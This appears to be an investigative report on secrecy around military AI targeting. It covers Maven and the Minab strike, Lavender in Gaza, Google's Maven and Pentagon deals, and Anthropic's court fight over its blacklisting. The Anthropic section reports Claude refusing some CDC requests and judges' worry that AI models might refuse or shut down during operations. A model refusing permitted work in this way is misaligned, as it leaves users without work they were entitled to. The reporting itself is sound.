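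*Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in its Iran campaign. The main one is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, radar signals and other data and can suggest targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Its use at Minab would therefore explain very little about why that strike went wrong, since nearly all the successful strikes used it too.

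In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said that the base had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Software that compares old and new images might have caught the change. Some of these people may have wanted to protect the AI programme, but other evidence supports them. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, and that the people who prepared the targets never learned of it. CNN's sources in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) said that senior commanders also bypassed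 database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date.

Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be right, since software that draws on an outdated list can recommend an outdated target. But neither shows whether commanders would have attacked the school without Maven, or whether the software's speed left people too little time to check the target. Human mistakes at Minab are fairly well established, but it is unknown whether AI contributed.

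At first Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. In a letter on 12 March, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than 100 other House Democrats asked him to say by 20 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. A Pentagon official told NBC News, "The incident is under investigation."

On the day of that letter, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described at a Palantir conference what Maven did in the Iran war. He said it found the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested munitions and attack routes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. ABC 17 News reports that he called the software "revolutionary" in a video Palantir posted that month. The Pentagon was willing to discuss Maven's part in the campaign but not in this strike.

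The first two stages of the military's damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week, according to Cohen's sources. In late June President Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

The Pentagon has withheld the investigators' findings, including any on Maven. A general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, submitted a first version of the report to CENTCOM in April. One US official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed more study. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an "unclassified accounting" in July, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee,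 told the Associated Press that he expected a full report.

On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The witness list in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names five people from campaign groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon, though the commission may not have invited anyone from there. Witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time for it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses could discuss AI targeting in general, but only the Pentagon could have told Congress how long anyone looked at the target in Minab.

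### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The dispute over Gaza is about the Israeli army's method of choosing targets throughout the war. By December 2023, two months after the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army said it had struck more than 22,000 targets there. It used the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, a database that uses AI to link individual men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

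The Israeli army has never kept the Gospel secret. Aviv Kohavi, who led the army until 2023, boasted that its targeting division had used the system to produce 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year previously. But outsiders don't know how many of the buildings Israel bombed after October 2023 were suggested by the Gospel. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, found that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded intelligence on the places they rejected. With few examples of non-targets, the system would struggle to recognise them.

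Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. The army's description differs from theirs:

| | Israeli army | Officers who spoke to journalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender is | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | An AI-powered database of suspected militants |
| Whether AI identifies militants | No, the army uses no such system | Yes, as many as 37,000 at one point |
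| What people check | Analysts must examine each target independently | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each |

The accounts in the third row may not contradict each other, because the army was citing its rules and the officer was describing his practice. Those in the second row are harder to reconcile, unless the army meant that AI only suggests possible militants and a person identifies them. That would be another technically accurate statement about human control that leaves out how much control the person had.

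According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after finding that it had correctly classified 90% of a sample. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 men with no real link to either group. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because Israel didn't attack everyone on the list, and a bomb on a militant's home can kill his family even when Lavender has classified him correctly.

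The army called some of the officers' claims baseless and said others misunderstood its directives. It has not published test results for Lavender or said how many attacks began with a name on the list. AI helped choose targets in Gaza, by the army's own account of the Gospel, but nobody outside the army can say how many civilians died because of AI errors and how many because commanders accepted a high civilian toll.

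### A student in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three US troops in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing beside it.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Project Maven's image-recognition software had helped identify the night's targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Independent, connects this statement with the Pentagon's admission that it killed al-Rawi. Together, the two disclosures would make his the first civilian death that any military has acknowledged from an AI-assisted strike.

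AI's role in the strike is unconfirmed. The Pentagon admitted the death, and Moore described that night's targeting in general terms, but no official has said that AI selected this car. Even if it did, the car may have been the right target. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so the mistake may have been in estimating who else the blast would kill. However, US officials have said that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in some conditions, which Airwars says include desert terrain like western Iraq.

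The military was slow to acknowledge the deaths. On 31 December 2024 it reported that the night's strikes had probably killed two civilians, but did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. In January 2025 it sent the family a short letter of condolence that did not describe the circumstances. A Pentagon report in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man.

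When the journalists asked about AI in March 2026, CENTCOM first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Both statements can be true if nobody recorded which targets the software suggested. In that case, the investigation would have found no indication of AI whether or not it was used, so its finding offers no reassurance. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, concludes in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military is not keeping records that would let it trace how a target was chosen. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

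An earlier strike has a better-documented link to AI, but the U.S. military has made no admission about it. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but a person, not the software, decided that it was a threat. The ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two farm workers and that a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, and Maven's role emerged only years later.

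### Strikes with no known link to AI

If fear of AI made the Pentagon secretive, it should be slower to admit civilian deaths when AI was involved. Outsiders can make a rough comparison for the United States, but they can't test the same idea for Israel because its army doesn't say which strikes used AI.

| Strike | Role of AI | Time until the military admitted civilian deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
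| Barisha, Syria, October 2019 | Detected the vehicle | Rejected the survivor's claim |
| Kabul, August 2021 | None known | Less than a month |
| North-west Syria, May 2023 | None known | About a year |
| Al-Qaim, Iraq, February 2024 | Possible | About 11 months |
| Ras Isa port, Yemen, April 2025 | None known | About 16 months |
| Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Unknown | No official admission by September 2026 |

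The Pentagon took responsibility for the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, and explained how it had happened. The 2023 strike killed a Syrian whom the military had mistaken for an al-Qaeda leader, and CENTCOM said it "acknowledges and regrets" the harm (Boccia, *US military acknowledges errant drone strike last year killed a civilian*, 2024). In the annual casualty report that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that it had killed 80 civilians at Ras Isa and 68 at a detention centre in Yemen (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

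There is no clear pattern. The military took longer to acknowledge the port strike than al-Rawi's death, and it can be slow or evasive even when no AI was involved. Six strikes under two presidents are too few to show a modest difference in disclosure, and "none known" may be wrong for some of them because the military doesn't look for AI when it assesses civilian harm. Minab should appear in the next annual report, but a death count would not establish what role Maven played.

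### Secrecy, law and public opinion

The need for operational secrecy explains some of this silence. An enemy who knew how Maven recognises targets could build better decoys, and one who knew which locations had outdated entries in the American target database could move equipment there. American forces were still striking Iran in July. But secrecy doesn't explain the refusal to say whose missile hit the school, since Iran was already saying so publicly. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM also restricted basic information that the armed services normally share with each other.

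Legal exposure is an equally good reason to say little about Minab. The law of war requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence violated this requirement. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A commander who bypassed a warning would have reason to keep quiet regardless of whether a person or a program had proposed the target.

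The best evidence that public opinion mattered is the timing. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the nearly finished Minab report would be withheld until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Keeping military information from Iran and avoiding war crimes charges do little to explain that date. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control". In 2025 a military intelligence assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, the agency's director had lost his job, and leaders didn't want a repeat.

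These accounts rest on anonymous sources and describe worry about how voters would see the war and the president. None mentions worry about public fear of AI. A ministry anxious about its AI programme would have had a reason to publish the report if human error alone caused the strike, because that would clear Maven, and a reason to hide it if Maven recommended the school. Commanders would look bad in either case, so the silence is poor evidence of what caused the strike.

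The Pentagon has also lost many of the people who would do this work. CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Staff shortages could explain slow or careless answers like those about al-Rawi, where the military may not know the answer, but they can't explain holding back a report that investigators had nearly finished.

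No public evidence shows which of the possible motives applies in the al-Rawi and Gaza cases. For Minab, the Pentagon could rule out the least flattering motive by publishing a redacted version of the report. It would need to withhold only what an enemy could use, which is unlikely to include whether a person checked the target. The inquiry was still open on 10 November, a week after the election, according to the Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026).

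## Why was Google's work on Project Maven kept quiet?

In September 2017, Google managers discussed by email whether to tell the public that the company was supplying AI for Project Maven, and what to leave out if they did. Some of these private messages have leaked, whereas accounts of the Pentagon's reasons for later withholding the Minab report come only from anonymous officials.

### What Google was building

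Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, approved the project in April 2017 after seeing a demonstration of software that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared in a drone video. A start-up had trained the software for $120,000, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven. The military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. In one case, five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot, Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*.

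Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, wanted to work with Google more than any other company. According to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix's (2026) interview with Manson, he approached Google's laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed to supply algorithms to recognise objects in drone footage. Cukor also hoped for what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war", which would let an operator click on a dot on a map, take its coordinates and target it. The Pentagon publicly described only software that searched video for objects.

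The project's early algorithms were poor. In Somalia, the software's labels flickered on and off because it processed each video frame separately, and analysts soon stopped using it. Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team had picked Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

### The emails

ECS Federal, a Virginia company, held the contract, and Google was its subcontractor. The Intercept (2018) described this as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Many suppliers sell to the US government through another firm, so the arrangement proves little by itself. The terms are better evidence of concealment. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the government, told colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and that the Pentagon "will not say anything about Google without our approval", according to The Intercept's *Leaked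 Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, advised the head of defence sales on how to publicise the deal. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, as Digital Journal reported. She was apparently proposing an announcement that left out AI, the main thing the Pentagon was paying for. She thought weaponised AI was perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field and called it "red meat to the media". Google Cloud's theme for the year was "Democratizing AI", Li had been talking about "Humanistic AI" for businesses, and she wanted to protect "these very positive images".

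Black argued for disclosure, warning that Google's involvement "will eventually get out" because journalists could request government records. "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" she asked. But in the same month she wrote about "the need to keep Google under the radar", according to The Intercept (2019). She seems to have cared more about controlling the timing than about openness for its own sake. Google made no announcement, but confirmed the work in March 2018 after the technology site Gizmodo reported it (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*).

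After the emails leaked, Li said in a statement to the *New York Times* that it was deeply against her principles to work on any project that she thought would weaponise AI. This is compatible with her email, since someone who thinks that labelling trucks in a video isn't weaponising AI can still dread being accused of it in headlines. But if Google had taken her advice, readers couldn't have decided for themselves whether the work weaponised AI.

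The emails also show that Black expected Google to earn $15 million over 18 months. She wrote that as the programme grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's future revenue, but she may have meant the budget for all of Maven's suppliers. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, later told worried staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. That would be about right as an annual figure, since $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year. But it leaves out the expected growth and a Pentagon cloud computing contract, worth $10 billion over ten years, that Google's managers considered "directly related" to Maven.

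### Whose interest was it?

In the published messages, Google's managers worry about journalists and the company's image. Nobody mentions a treaty, a ban or public support for military AI. Li's reason for keeping the work quiet would have applied equally to any customer whose name embarrassed Google.

The emails therefore support the prediction that companies with many civilian customers will be quieter about weapons work than companies without them. Palantir, which took over part of Google's role, put its branding on Maven documents until its supporters in the Pentagon asked it not to "make such a big deal" of itself, Manson told Hendrix. Although two companies are a small sample, the contrast between them is large.

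The emails are second-hand evidence of the Pentagon's motives, because only Black describes what the Pentagon had agreed to. It may simply have made a concession to a supplier it badly wanted because it lost nothing by it.

The Pentagon's conduct after the story broke is more informative. When The Intercept asked for records about Google's part in Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. In a December 2018 memo, a senior official argued that an enemy could use the information to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI and endanger lives. This is a good reason to hide the software's error rate, but it can hardly apply to all 5,000 pages. The official relied on a law that mostly protects information about things like explosives stores and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, suggested to The Intercept that officials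 withheld everything to avoid the work of reviewing each page.

Eleven months later, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, blamed the dispute on a lack of transparency. In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, he complained of "wild stories" and said that Maven had not been a weapons project. FedScoop noted that the project's official name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team.

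Some of the wild stories were right. Manson found that the Maven team had been trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps on missiles, and she calls the campaigners' worries about this "well-founded". Kraus writes that General Chris Donahue, who used Maven to help Ukraine find Russian targets, later agreed that it was a weapons system. So the Pentagon had wider ambitions for Maven than it described publicly. This gap is closer to the original claim about defence interests than anything in Google's emails. But it concerns the project's aims, not a danger that officials had measured and then denied. Manson did not say whether the team kept quiet because of voters, engineers or China.

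### The protest and the pledge

About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Maven in 2018, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The petitioners wrote that the contract put "Google's reputation at risk". Li had shared that worry but drawn a different conclusion. On 1 June, Google said it would let the contract expire the following March.

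Six days later, Google published principles for AI. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the principles ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The pledge covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Google could have argued that this allowed Maven, since its algorithms only labelled objects, while people decided what to attack. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, later described leaving Maven as pressing "the reset button" on one contract, not as a judgement on military work.

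The protest had more effect on who worked on Maven than on what Maven did. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that more than a dozen large defence firms had offered to take over. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan, first under Google and then under another company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Google's successor also ran some of its Maven work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, according to an email from Walker that The Intercept (2019) obtained. Google's ethics reviewers had approved this.

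Google gradually returned to defence work. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of its staff, asked it to drop its military contracts, as Nover reports in *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google deleted the weapons and surveillance pledge. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership. Pentagon staff have used Google's Gemini models for office work since December 2025.

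### The agreement of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Classified networks have no connection to Google's systems, so the company cannot see what users ask its AI to do. Google signed a classified agreement at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

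Google's agreement with the Pentagon lets it use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But lawyers and other experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) think this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto lawful operations, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. One of the lawyers, Charlie Bullock, thought OpenAI's contract contained a stronger promise on surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

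Once the press had the story, Google's public tone was very different from Li's. The company told the Washington Examiner that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" serving national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). But a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the agreement or had signed it, and that an internal memo about military partnerships didn't explicitly mention it. By 2026, Google was apparently more worried about its engineers' reaction to military AI than about the public's.

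The fullest inside account is *Why I Left Google DeepMind* by Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the agreement. Turner describes trying to preserve the old commitment. He thought Google could easily withstand losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines.

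Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative. Under it, Google would still have sold AI to the military for missile defence and logistics, but would have required human control over each use of force and banned AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-person board would have reviewed contracts. Managers could have overruled the board, but Google would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner says he never received an assessment. Meanwhile, other senior managers assured him that Google wouldn't sign.

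This is one participant's view, and Turner warns readers that they can't check his descriptions of private conversations. He infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign. That is possible, but Dean may also have made the threat and lost. (Dean left Google in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), which need not have had anything to do with the Pentagon.)

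Turner's claim about the principles is better supported. The 2018 text listed applications that Google would not pursue, whatever their benefits, and the new text has no such list. Yet Hassabis had told an interviewer that "nothing's changed" about the principles, because the rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That comparison is difficult for a supplier that cannot find out how its customer uses the product.

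### Why staff had more leverage in 2018

| | 2018 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who signed | About 4,000 | More than 580 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| When most could have known | Six months after Google got the contract | Around the day of signing |
| Money at stake | $15 million at first, with hopes of much more | A share of a classified AI market worth tens of billions |
| Google's written limits on weapons | None until June | Removed in February 2025 |
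| Result | Google didn't renew | Google kept the agreement |

The smaller number of signatures doesn't prove that fewer employees objected. Some didn't know about the letter, and a third of those who signed it wanted to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. An engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the project. Employees also have little leverage if they expect to be replaced, and the engineer pointed to layoffs and to managers' hopes that AI could replace some engineers.

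Rivals' willingness to work with the Pentagon can't explain much of the difference between 2018 and 2026. Google could also say in 2026 that its rivals had accepted similar terms, but rivals were eager for Maven in 2018 too. The consequences of refusing had changed more. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and withdrew from the competition for the $10 billion contract, and officials called it unpatriotic. By April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing such terms.

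Staff still have some influence. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Employee protests and a customer boycott led OpenAI's chief executive to apologise for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promise to renegotiate parts of it. Objections seem to work better when a contract is obviously for weapons, or when customers also object.

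More engineers have left Google since. Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids at DeepMind, resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had signed a lifetime promise not to disparage the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that after she spoke out, Google told its British staff it would not enforce the promise against former workers who criticise the company. Such clauses can keep alarming information from the public even when no ministry has asked for secrecy.

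### Engineers as an audience

The 2018 protest surprised many Pentagon leaders, C4ISRNET (2018) reported. On 28 June about 50 defence officials received an internal memo that read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." According to the memo, the Pentagon could not compete with its adversaries unless it won the "hearts and minds" of key supporters. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the Pentagon's review of AI ethics, told the Center for Public Integrity that China can conscript its experts, whereas American engineers "have to choose to work with us".

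The newsroom describes two measures to soften the engineers' opposition. The Pentagon created a centre for military AI whose first major project was disaster relief. It also asked a board of technology executives and other outsiders to propose ethical rules, which led to the five principles it adopted in 2020. Marcuse said the board was seeking out critics and that the Pentagon had to be willing to accept some constraints. The disaster relief project may still have been useful and the principles sincere, even if officials chose them partly for their appeal.

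Before the protest, defence officials had been discussing whether to tell the military's own weapons engineers more clearly that Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The dispute with Google halted that discussion, at least for a time, while Pentagon leaders tried to win over the board. This is unusually direct evidence that officials held back a true but alarming message because they worried about how AI specialists, much more than the general public, might react.

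Stuart Russell suggested another way to reassure engineers: a treaty banning autonomous weapons. He told Discover for *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* that Google's researchers could then work on defence without worrying that their AI would kill people. The Pentagon has instead made itself less dependent on any one company's staff. In 2026 it signed agreements with eight technology companies, and an official said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider.

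Engineers' opinions still affect how reliable a supplier looks. In March 2026, according to a *New York Times* report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to depend on Google because it had left Maven and because its researchers were publicly backing Anthropic in court. The Pentagon signed with Google anyway. With eight suppliers, it can withstand a revolt at one of them, so engineers would probably have to organise across several companies to regain the influence they had in 2018. About 800 people at Google and 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter in February 2026, but both companies later signed with the Pentagon.

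## Was Anthropic punished for its warnings about military AI?

In March 2026, weeks before Google signed its classified agreement, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, says the government punished it for speaking publicly about the dangers of military AI. The government says it shut out a supplier it could no longer trust. By the end of September, each side had won in one court.

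### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see or block military users' requests to Claude, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep to these terms.

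In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI memo required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause removes the supplier's own limits, so that only the law and the Pentagon's policies restrict how it uses the product. That leaves few restrictions on autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits them with senior approval.

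Over the winter Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, but both sides were also talking in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Then events moved quickly:

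- 24 February: Hegseth tells Amodei that Claude has "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns are "understandable". He gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses in a public statement.
- 27 February, 3:47 p.m.: President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth orders the Pentagon to designate the company a risk and forbids military contractors to do any business with it.
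- 2 March: Michael writes a four-page memo on why Anthropic is a risk.
- 3 March: Hegseth signs the formal designation.
- 4 March: Anthropic receives the letter. The same morning, Michael emails Amodei about the contract and says, "I think we are very close here."
- 5 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The appeals court dates this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

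### Two laws, two rulings

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers military systems, and it excludes the supplier from defence work. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
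| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Who heard the challenge | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld by two to one on 25 September |

Lin had already suspended the government's orders in March. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacks, and saw no connection between those and an open argument about a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing showed it had considered milder measures. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence,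 but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Section 4713 doesn't require an adversary, so Anthropic lost one of its best arguments. But the law covers only a risk that somebody may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. To uphold the designation, the majority had to treat the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as such a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of this reasoning, and that Congress's own words describe different threats.

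The two courts also read the facts differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The D.C. majority cited Claude's refusals of requests from government users, apparently including these, as evidence that it might fail when the Pentagon needed it. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

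In the second incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. In the D.C. majority's view, the dispute left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Lin found no sign that anybody at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object. Lin's more detailed account makes sabotage look very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the milder worry that Claude might refuse a task at a bad moment.

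Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued in her dissent that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since she would have had little reason to dissent if she thought Anthropic met the definition.

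Together the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it for other customers. This is why Michael could post, after one of Lin's rulings, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported.

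Neither case is necessarily over. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's August decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The judges had not decided by 20 November. Morse thinks they will probably agree to a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

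### Why the Pentagon wanted no limits

A commander needs to know before a battle that the software will work as intended. A phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" is vague, and might or might not cover a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. If the supplier interprets the phrase, unelected executives get a say in a military operation. Michael told the court that this was a practical problem. He said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them "in real time" if it wanted an exception.

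A friendlier contract would not settle everything either, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company chooses, and these can lead the model to refuse a task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority thought that the president and the secretary, not a company or a court, should balance this risk against the risks of using AI too freely.

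Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute was the only outsider to file a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. case, compared with 15 briefs for Anthropic. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

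This is a strong argument for buying AI from another supplier. It also gives the Pentagon a reason to look beyond its own contracts with Anthropic, because other contractors could build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael's memo did not mention this problem.

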